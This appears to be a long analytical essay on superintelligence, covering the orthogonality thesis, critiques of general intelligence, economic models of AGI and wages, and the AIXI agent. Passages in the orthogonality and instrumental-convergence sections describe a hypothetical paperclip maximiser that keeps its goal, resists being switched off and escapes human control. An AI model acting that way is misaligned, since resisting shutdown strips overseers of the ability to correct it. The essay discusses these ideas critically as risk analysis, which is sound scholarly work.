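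In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. On this account, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser can understand ethics and reflect on its goals. But it needs a standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch under duress, and Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser takes up conservation, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

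Häggström answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by distinguishing the ability to consider a thought from believing it. The Go machine can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, the thought is false, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to reject it, just as it is more likely to reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

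This reply answers the charge of equivocation fairly well. A machine can think more widely about means without adopting different ends. People sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that a general intelligence can do so, and Müller and Cannon's argument requires that every superintelligence would. The reply is less successful at showing that a paperclip maximiser is a realistic kind of machine. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a brilliant machine could not see beyond paperclips, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. That defends the thesis by definition, and it does not show which of the two machines a company would actually end up with.

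Häggström admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind. It could not have one if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. In that case, a superintelligence that understood morality and went on turning people into paperclips would be a contradiction. The thought experiment would then fail even as a counterexample, which only has to be conceivable.

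Häggström doubts that all three claims are true and approaches the question in terms of probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that at least one of them is false, and that the risk of catastrophe would then be 20%. The overall risk is at least 10%. It could be higher, because an objective morality might not favour human survival. Bostrom has considered the possibility that it would require turning all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. But the 20% already includes the chance that someone builds the machine, and it cannot be derived from the dispute about goals and intelligence. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, and explains his reasons in a separate book.

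### Is general intelligence an empty idea?

Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence itself. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares it to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, and to the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Scientists dropped both when they found better explanations. Vallor holds that general intelligence likewise "does not refer to anything real". In an abstract for a Santa Fe Institute seminar, Vallor urges policymakers to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but lack.

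When chemists stopped using phlogiston to explain fire, they did not conclude that there were no fires. Likewise, even if people have no single quality of general intelligence, a machine might still be able to do what people do. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by how well the machine performs and leaves open what produces the performance. Vallor's comparison of general intelligence to phlogiston does weaken arguments that treat general intelligence as a cause, such as the claim that a machine good at both chess and programming must have a lot of it and will therefore be good at diplomacy.

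An October 2025 blog post, *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, accepts Vallor's scientific point but compares AGI to a word processor. Processing words is not a single scientific capability either. Typewriters did part of it long before computers, and people still earn a living by writing. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and it transformed the work of secretaries without taking over all of it. AGI could similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

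This reply works for human-level AGI. "Enough tasks" is vague, but so is "word processor", and existing jobs provide a list to check the machine against. The reply doesn't extend to superintelligence, which would also have to do things that nobody can do and that no job description covers. The post concedes that the lack of a scientific general intelligence limits what a superintelligence could be like. A human-level AGI product also wouldn't create Bostrom's solved world, because replacing most paid work makes people redundant only in the shallow sense. Deep redundancy requires a machine that does virtually everything better than people do.

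A product can also be easy to describe and have obvious uses but still be impossible, like an engine that needs no fuel.

A February 2026 commentary in *Nature* defends the concept differently. According to a University of California report by Johnson, it argues that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task, and that we should judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence of what they can do. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this relies on functionalism, a theory of mind that focuses on how a machine behaves and has influenced thinking about AI since Turing. The objection matters to the question of whether a machine thinks, but much less to someone about to lose a job to it or to the argument about extinction, since both depend on what the machine does.

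Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a broader complaint in a 2024 paper and in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) lists three fallacies he finds behind fears of extinction: imagining that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's, crediting machines with human desires and an instinct for self-preservation, and overrating the power of superior calculation.

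Vallor's argument and the replies to it already cover general intelligence. Mueller's objection about human desires doesn't fit the paperclip maximiser well, since Bostrom chose its goal for being unlike anything a person would want. The argument doesn't assume an instinct for self-preservation either. It relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. For example, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't make paperclips afterwards. The claim may be false, but it isn't anthropomorphic. Mueller's point about power is stronger. A machine could reason far better than people without having unlimited power over the physical world, and a warning has to explain how superior reasoning would give it that power.

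### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea of general intelligence but reject the idea that it is a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no principled way to decide how much each should count towards a total.

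Suppose one system scores 90 at proving theorems and 30 at handling objects, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second system is ahead by 65 to 60. If theorem proving counts for 80% of the total, the first is ahead by 78 to 62. Neither weighting is wrong, so there is no fact about which system is more intelligent overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. For example, researchers can alter a picture in ways no person would notice and make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. This doesn't show that the classifier is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test shows little about what else a machine can do.

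One reply is that superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. A third system that scored 95 at theorems and 80 at handling objects would be better than both of the others at each task, so it would beat them under any weighting. Likewise, if a machine is better than people at every task, we don't need to combine its scores to rank it above them. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in much this way, as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, although they also rank machines by the Legg–Hutter score, which uses a particular weighting.

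The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so the weights can still matter a little. A machine that beats people by 10 points on 99 tasks and loses by 50 points on one leads by 9.4 points on average if the tasks are weighted equally. People come out ahead only if the one exception gets more than a sixth of the total weight. A critic might reasonably give it that much if the task were, say, understanding what other people want, but would have to justify the choice.

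A bigger problem is how to count tasks. A classifier can make fewer errors than people at recognising images overall but more on doctored images, so people do better at a task only if recognising doctored images counts as a separate one. A critic who divides tasks finely enough can probably always find some that people do better, and a defender can merge them again. The comparison therefore needs a fixed list of tasks, and the list should depend on the question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

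*Deep Utopia* needs a machine with a very long list of abilities, because people would still have something to do if they were better at even a few useful things. The list is much shorter for the argument about extinction, which needs only the abilities that would put the machine beyond human control. Such a machine could still be very bad at folding laundry. Strange intelligence might also make the danger harder to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

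Comparing machines task by task can establish that one is better than another, but not that it is twice as intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that anyone who draws a curve of intelligence rising exponentially has to put a quantity on the vertical axis. Predictions of an intelligence explosion therefore need either a scale for intelligence or a more specific quantity, such as the speed at which a machine does research.

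Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think a machine with superhuman strengths and some remaining gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything, because brains and computers work so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. Existing systems are uneven, but a difference in design is mainly a reason to expect different mistakes. A machine could make mistakes that no person would make and still make fewer mistakes than people do at every task.

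### From possible to likely

Even if the concept is sound and the paperclip maximiser is possible, it may not be likely. Georges Perec wrote a French novel without the letter e, for example, but that doesn't make the next French novel likely to lack it. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) treats the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds can exist, and adds that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that people will build it.

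The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two claims that both appear in the literature as "the orthogonality thesis". The weaker claim is that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The stronger is that a highly intelligent machine is almost as likely to have any one set of motivations as any other. The paperclip story supports the weaker claim, but a warning about real machines requires something closer to the stronger one, or separate evidence that dangerous goals are likely.

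*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it completely separates intelligence from values. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This doesn't count against the weaker thesis, because facts about how animals evolved don't limit what minds are possible. It could count against the stronger thesis, but only if the way engineers train machines ties learning to values as evolution did.

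The warning also needs further premises. One is instrumental convergence, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that its leading defences do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will seek power with catastrophic results. Each additional premise lowers the probability that the whole scenario will occur. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Either figure might justify precautions, though very different ones, and a thought experiment cannot establish which is closer to the truth.

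A thought experiment can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions an argument leaves unstated. Before Müller and Cannon's challenge, a reader might not have noticed that the warning depends on whether moral knowledge compels action. Anyone who now wants to reject the warning on those grounds knows which three claims to defend. But a thought experiment cannot show that the machine will exist. Galileo could calculate how a ball would move if it gained speed evenly, but he had to roll one down a board to find out whether it did.

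## Artificial general intelligence in economic models

Economists also reason about machines that nobody has built, but they write their assumptions as equations, so they can change one assumption, recalculate and see whether the conclusion still holds. Their models usually describe AGI rather than a superintelligence. Economists often define AGI more strictly than other writers do, as AI that can do every task people can do rather than most of them, and much of the disagreement about its effects comes from this difference.

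### An economy where computers can do all the work

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides the economy into many kinds of work. People can do each kind, and computers may be able to do it too, at some cost in computing power. If replacing one person takes α units of computing power, the amount of that work the economy completes is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing the work and Q is the computing power that firms devote to it. If no amount of computing power can replace a person, α is infinite. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, and doubling every amount doubles output.

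Restrepo makes two assumptions:

- The economy develops AGI, so α becomes finite for every kind of work.
- Total computing power is finite at any moment but grows without bound.

The first assumption means that some engineering could replace people at every task at some price, which may be more than anyone would want to pay. Restrepo considers the objection that some work, such as therapy, needs a human touch. An AI that matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never tired might be too expensive to use, but he doubts that many patients would insist on a human instead. On this view, the human touch makes α large but finite.

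Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more and more of it or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests energy production, science and logistics as examples. Other work is "supplementary" ("accessory" in an earlier draft), meaning that the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Possible examples are hospitality, literature and academic economics.

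Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so if only people did a certain kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew. The shortage would become so costly that firms would use computers for that work too. This result holds even though the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, might suggest that people could keep some bottleneck work for themselves.

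From then on, a worker is worth exactly as much as the computing power that the worker frees for other uses. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human labour, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H).

Suppose that H is 100 units. When Q is also 100, workers receive 50% of all income. They receive 9.1% when Q is 1,000 and 1.0% when it is 10,000. Their share falls because total income grows while their wages stay the same. Wages do not change because each worker still saves the same amount of computing power, and each unit of computing power still produces A.

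In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income converges to zero as computing power grows without bound. No economy has infinite computing power, so zero is a limit property without a limit system, like the surface-to-volume ratio of Norton's growing sphere. But the share is already very small at finite levels of computing power, so the conclusion does not depend on reaching the limit.

Restrepo's result depends on a great deal of computing power. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion brains perform nearly 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the computers. If replacing people took as much computing as their brains do, computing power would have to double about 16 times before labour's share of income fell to half, and six or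 seven times more before it fell to 1%. At the higher estimate, reaching half would take about 23 doublings. Nobody knows how much computing power replacing people would take, and the amount could lie outside this range. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, but the result needs no more than about 10³⁰, so it could hold even if the physical limit were much lower.

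In a footnote to the July 2025 draft, Restrepo wrote that AGI as he defined it does not need to be superintelligent. The published working paper omits this sentence, but its mathematics still requires only that machines can match people at each kind of work, however inefficiently.

### When one task is out of reach

The first assumption matters much more than its wording suggests. Consider an economy with two equally important tasks that complement each other, so that doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other:

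Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Suppose that people do only the second task and supply one unit of it, while computers can do only the first. Output is 1 when computers also supply one unit and 1.98 when they supply 100, and it never exceeds 2 however much they supply. If computers could do both tasks equally cheaply, output would instead grow in proportion to the total amount of computing power and labour.

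| Computing power | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computers can do both tasks** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labour's share | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| **Computers can do only the first task** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Labour's share | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

Full automation leaves workers with almost none of the income, but if one essential task remains unautomated, they receive almost all of it. Almost full automation is therefore a bad approximation to full automation, and using one to predict the other would get the direction of change in labour's share wrong.

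The size of the effect depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value below 1 means that the tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

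(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The two-task economy has σ = ½ and s = ½, which gives its ceiling of 2. For the real economy, Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise US GDP by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Making half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If σ were ¾, the same change would more than triple GDP, and if σ were 1 or more, GDP would have no upper limit.

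The contrast between full and almost full automation can take a long time to appear. Suppose that computers can do the second task, but need 10,000 times as much computing power for it as for the first. At first nobody uses them for it, and the economy follows the lower half of the table. Replacing people becomes profitable only when computing power passes 100 units, when labour's share is already 99%. The wage then stops rising, and labour's share falls to 50% at 10,000 units and to 1% at a million. As long as the second task requires a finite amount of computing power, output eventually grows without limit, but workers who had seen their share rise from 50% to 99% could not tell from the figures that it was about to fall.

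Jones and Tonetti compare simulations based on the history of American business. In one, machines eventually do every task, and in another, people keep 3% of tasks forever. The two economies end up completely different, but their growth is indistinguishable for the first 75 years. For anyone planning for the next few decades, how quickly machines take over the other tasks may therefore matter more than whether they ever do the last 3%.

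### Wages near full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages could change as machines take over more human tasks. They rank tasks by how much computing each one takes and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold, which rises over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. Wages can also collapse while some tasks still require people.

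To see why, suppose there are three machines for every worker, a machine and a worker are equally productive at any task both can do, and σ is again ½. When machines can do nothing, the wage is 1. When they can do half of all tasks, it is 2.25, because machines are plentiful and the workers who complement them are scarce. When they can do three quarters of the tasks, the wage is back to 1, because machines also make up three quarters of the workforce and workers are no longer scarce. If machines can do still more, there are too few remaining tasks to occupy every worker, so some workers go back to tasks that machines can do, and all workers earn what a machine earns.

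Building more machines can reverse the fall in wages. If there were 99 machines per worker instead of three, and machines could still do only three quarters of the tasks, the wage would be above 13. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, AI rapidly automates a large block of work and wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up, because many harder tasks are left for workers. Under full automation, wages cannot recover this way. In the example, the wage is 1 whether there are three machines per worker or 99.

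Restrepo reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as without it. In the supporting thought experiment, some workers set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If they could produce more there than they add to the AGI economy, moving there would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Their pay in the AGI economy must therefore be at least as high as it was before AGI.

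The two results are compatible. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, which corresponds to the wage of 1 at the start of the example. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse from the higher level that people earn when machines do only some of the work, and today's workers already benefit from a great many machines. Wages could therefore fall a long way from that level and still satisfy Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the AI-free zone needs land or energy that data centres also need, although AGI might increase the supply of both.

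Societies could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of them, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. This is an exception to Restrepo's therapist argument, since more computing power does not help if the public values judges for being human.

### Growth that feeds on itself

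Restrepo finds that once AGI can do all bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If it can also do scientific research, output grows faster:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If computing power grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15% a year. Restrepo concludes that AGI can sustain exponential growth but does not lead to a "singularity", in which growth accelerates without limit.

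That conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption, which in this version fixes the growth rate of computing power in advance. In reality, people use some of the economy's output to build computers. With β = 2, ten times as much computing power eventually yields about 32 times as much output. If people spent a constant share of that output on new computers at a constant price, the stock of computers would grow faster and faster. Restrepo acknowledges that a growth explosion requires an explosion in computing power, but the model cannot show whether one would happen, because it takes computing power as given.

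Economic models in which machines can accumulate often produce explosive growth. In the simplest case, machines do all the work and output is BK, where K is the stock of machines and B is the output of each. If people invest a fifth of output and a twentieth of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows at a rate of 0.2B − 0.05. That is 5% a year when B is 0.5 and 15% when B is 1. The growth rate is constant as long as B stays the same, but it keeps rising if the machines also do research that raises B. Jones and Tonetti cite several works, including a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, that highlight the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) obtain explosive growth together with stagnant long-run wages.

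Some of these models reach infinite output at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the date shows only when some limit missing from the model must start to restrain growth. Korinek and Suh add one possible limit, a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. In their model, this scarcity can make the economy stagnate and wages collapse. The models are more informative about whether growth would speed up than about how far it would go.

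### Are the sceptics assuming a weaker machine?

*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by the economist Cunningham, asks what would happen if computers could do everything that any person can do, including physical work through robots. Cunningham thinks many economists avoid this question. He treats the objection that AGI will never arrive as a separate matter, and says that such a machine may be centuries away. He argues that if one did exist, standard models would predict unprecedented growth.

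Cunningham starts with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and assumes that their number doubles every year. In a standard model with a two-thirds labour share, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. He writes that doubling labour would raise GDP by a third, but the correct figure is about 59%, since 2^(2/3) is 1.59, so he understates his case. That figure applies only when the whole labour force doubles. With about 170 million human workers in America, the first doubling of AGIs would raise effective labour from 270 million to 370 million and output by about 23%. Annual growth would then approach 59% as AGIs came to outnumber people, and would go higher if firms built more machinery and buildings for them to use.

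Slow adoption would not hold growth back for long. Cunningham supposes that potential output doubles every year but that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year (a half-life of 20 years). After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level and actual output has nearly tripled. From then on, actual output grows almost as fast as potential output.

Cunningham suggests that colleagues who predict modest growth are assuming a machine weaker than AGI. He argues that if people still have to do some essential task, AGI has not arrived. He cites Jones and Tonetti's paper as an example, and its results support his point. Jones and Tonetti predict explosive growth if machines eventually do everything, but slow growth as long as the tasks that still need people are "weak links", scarce tasks that hold back total output.

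Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed speed of progress. In the March 2026 version of the paper, if AI continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than in the scenarios Jones considers.

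The historical evidence behind the model is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". On their main estimate, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

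There is better evidence that weak links exist. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive. Jones (2026) explains in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is strong evidence about machines that do only some tasks, but we can infer little from it about a machine that could also choose the matrix.

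Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply similar reasoning to single jobs. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task ruins the product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If a worker does each of a job's ten tasks at 90% quality, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or 35% of the ideal. If machines do nine of the tasks at 99%, the result rises to 82%, and the worker can spend the whole day improving the tenth. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the machines make the remaining human task more valuable. This reason for higher pay disappears once a machine can do the tenth task well too.

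Cunningham is therefore right that much of the dispute is about when AGI will arrive, not what it would do. But he goes too far in saying that a bottleneck must mean AGI isn't here yet. Land, energy and minerals are not tasks, and a machine that could do everything people do would still need them. He accepts that fixed inputs must eventually limit growth, and that limit could come early. Suppose an input nobody can expand accounts for 5% of GDP and everything else becomes unlimited. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output could grow 20-fold if σ is ½, but less than fourfold if σ is 0.3. An economist could fully accept Cunningham's conception of AGI and still expect growth to slow after a few years, though AGIs might find substitutes for the scarce input, as people often have.

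Cunningham also considers the possibility that people will always prefer some services from other people. He replies that this would affect workers' share of income, but production of everything else would keep doubling. The lower half of the table illustrates this if the second task is human company. Computers supply 100 times as much of the first good as before, but measured output less than doubles because people now value the extra goods so little. GDP could therefore grow modestly even while factories and laboratories change radically.

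### Labour, capital or neither

A different criticism is that the standard categories do not fit AGI. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Workers learn and make decisions, but they cannot be owned and their number changes slowly. Firms can own capital, such as tractors, and build it in any quantity, but it can't decide what to do next. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that AGIs might multiply as fast as capital while learning and acting as people do. Economists who think of AGIs as capital may expect them to make workers more productive, as tractors did, while those who think of them as labour may forget that a company can copy them.

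Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more specific version of this complaint about Jones and Tonetti. Their model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI and who could take over tasks now limited by slow-growing human labour. It also assumes that new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. Adding digital workers and targeted research to the model would probably speed up growth, but Coey has not built a version to show by how much.

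The criticism has less force against Restrepo. In his model, computing power grows like capital and does the work of labour, and the formula for wages holds whatever we call it. The essay's other questions are harder for him to answer. Restrepo concludes that nearly all income will go to the owners of computing power and suggests sharing it through a universal income or public ownership. This assumes that people own the machines and that governments can still enforce property rights and collect taxes. If AIs owned capital and spent money on their own goals, total output could grow just as fast without people getting any of it.

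Comparative advantage is another theorem that can be true but unhelpful. It implies that people will always have something to trade, but the essay notes that their wages could still be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that wage, dealing with a slow human worker could cost more than the worker produces, and nobody would hire one. Restrepo's guarantee rules out wages that low only while land, energy and other resources are not scarce.

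The essay accepts narrow models as long as economists state clearly where they apply, but objects when readers take them for forecasts of the whole future. By that standard, Restrepo's central result is sound. If machines can replace people at every kind of bottleneck work using a finite amount of computing power, and the computing power available grows far enough beyond that amount, labour's share of income becomes very small. The equations cannot show that the amount is finite for any particular kind of work, so engineers have to find out by building machines that do the work.

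The models can help researchers decide what to measure. Many studies of automation score each task in a job by how well AI can do it and then add up the scores. Gans and Goldfarb warn that when tasks are complements, these totals overstate how many workers AI will displace. A machine that scores 99% on nine tasks and zero on the tenth averages about 89%, but it cannot replace a worker who does all ten if the tenth is essential.

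## The mathematical theory of a maximally capable agent

In 2000 Marcus Hutter completely defined an agent, AIXI, and derived its abilities from the definition, whereas economists take a machine's abilities as given and ask what would follow. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, likens the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of physics textbooks. According to the entry, AIXI could solve more or less any ordinary problem that a person or even an intergalactic civilisation could solve. Whether it could depends on a choice that Hutter's definition leaves open.

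### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest total reward over its lifetime, with later rewards counting for less if the lifetime is infinite. At the start it knows nothing about the environment, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis. An environment here is a program that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards.
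2. Give each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start out more likely.
3. After each observation, reduce the weight of environments that made it unlikely and drop those that ruled it out.
4. For each possible action, calculate the expected total reward across the remaining environments, assuming the best possible choices afterwards.
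5. Take the action with the highest expected reward, then return to step 3.

Steps 1 to 3 come from a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The predictor it describes learns quickly, in the sense that if a program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length.

Suppose only two environments were possible, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing red gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Pressing blue gives a reward of 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other. The simpler environment's program is 2 bits long and the other's is 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, and the simpler environment has a probability of two-thirds.

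If AIXI can press only one button once, it presses red, because red's expected reward is 0.5 and blue's is 0.33. With three presses, pressing red every time yields an expected total of 1.5. Pressing blue first yields 3 in total if blue gives a reward, and 1 if it doesn't, because AIXI then switches to red. The expected total is 1.67, so AIXI tries blue. It explores without being programmed to, whenever the information is expected to add more reward later than AIXI gives up to get it.

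Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments with these weights. In some individual environments, AIXI gets less than the highest possible reward. In the example, it wastes a press if blue gives no reward.

### Measuring intelligence across all environments

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence:

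Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers all computable environments.

With only three environments, the sum is easy to calculate:

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
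| Generalist's reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The specialist scores higher because it excels in the simplest environment. If we reverse the complexities, so that that environment has K = 3, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.44. The generalist now scores higher, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

Such a reversal is possible because a program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program. If translation takes c bits in either direction, switching machines changes K by at most c and a weight by a factor of at most 2^c, which is about a thousand for ten bits. This does little harm in pure prediction, because a bad starting weight adds only a limited number of errors before the data outweigh it.

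An agent also decides which data it sees, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can go badly wrong. They took an arbitrary computable rule of behaviour and built a reference machine that gives a high weight to a punishing environment. This environment looks normal while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Since the agent never departs from the rule, it never finds out whether the punishment is real.

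In one version of the construction, AIXI gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99%. AIXI then expects a reward below 0.01 for breaking the rule, so it obeys any rule it expects to earn more than that. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, and the rule gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI follows the rule and scores 1/3, less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing.

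So any computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost maximally intelligent on some reference machine, and AIXI itself scores almost zero on others. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural reference machine. The machines in their proofs are contrived and a researcher would be unlikely to choose one by accident, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Requiring short translations to and from an ordinary machine doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the ordinary machine.

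More exploration would correct AIXI's false belief. But an agent that explores enough to learn every environment has to try actions that are very likely to be dangerous, even by its own estimate. It can also qualify as optimal in the long run by falling into a trap it cannot leave, because every action there is equally good.

Another option is to compare agents without weights. As the discussion of strange intelligence showed, a machine that beats people at every task on a fixed list ranks above them whatever the weights. This method fails if the list includes all computable environments. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct an environment that rewards any chosen policy and punishes a given rival, so no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Even a superintelligence would lose to a stone in an environment that rewards keeping still. Comparisons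 between machines and people therefore need a narrower list, such as the tasks that matter to people. Genewein and colleagues consider this restriction, but warn that a strict version would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

### Why nobody can run AIXI, and how close a computer can get

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no computer can run AIXI, whichever reference machine is used to define it. Their proof starts by supposing that a computer could, in which case someone could write an environment that runs a copy of AIXI to compute its next action. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the copy does, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else.

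This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight w greater than zero. AIXI always acts like its copy, so it receives no reward. As it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, the reward it expects from continuing to match the copy falls towards zero. Acting differently has an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI should eventually switch. By assumption it never does, and this contradiction means that no program computes AIXI.

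Sources seem to disagree on whether a computer can approximate AIXI. According to the abstract of the same paper, AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation", whereas Genewein and colleagues write that algorithms can approximate it from below, and do so better with more computing power. The body of the paper shows how both claims can be right.

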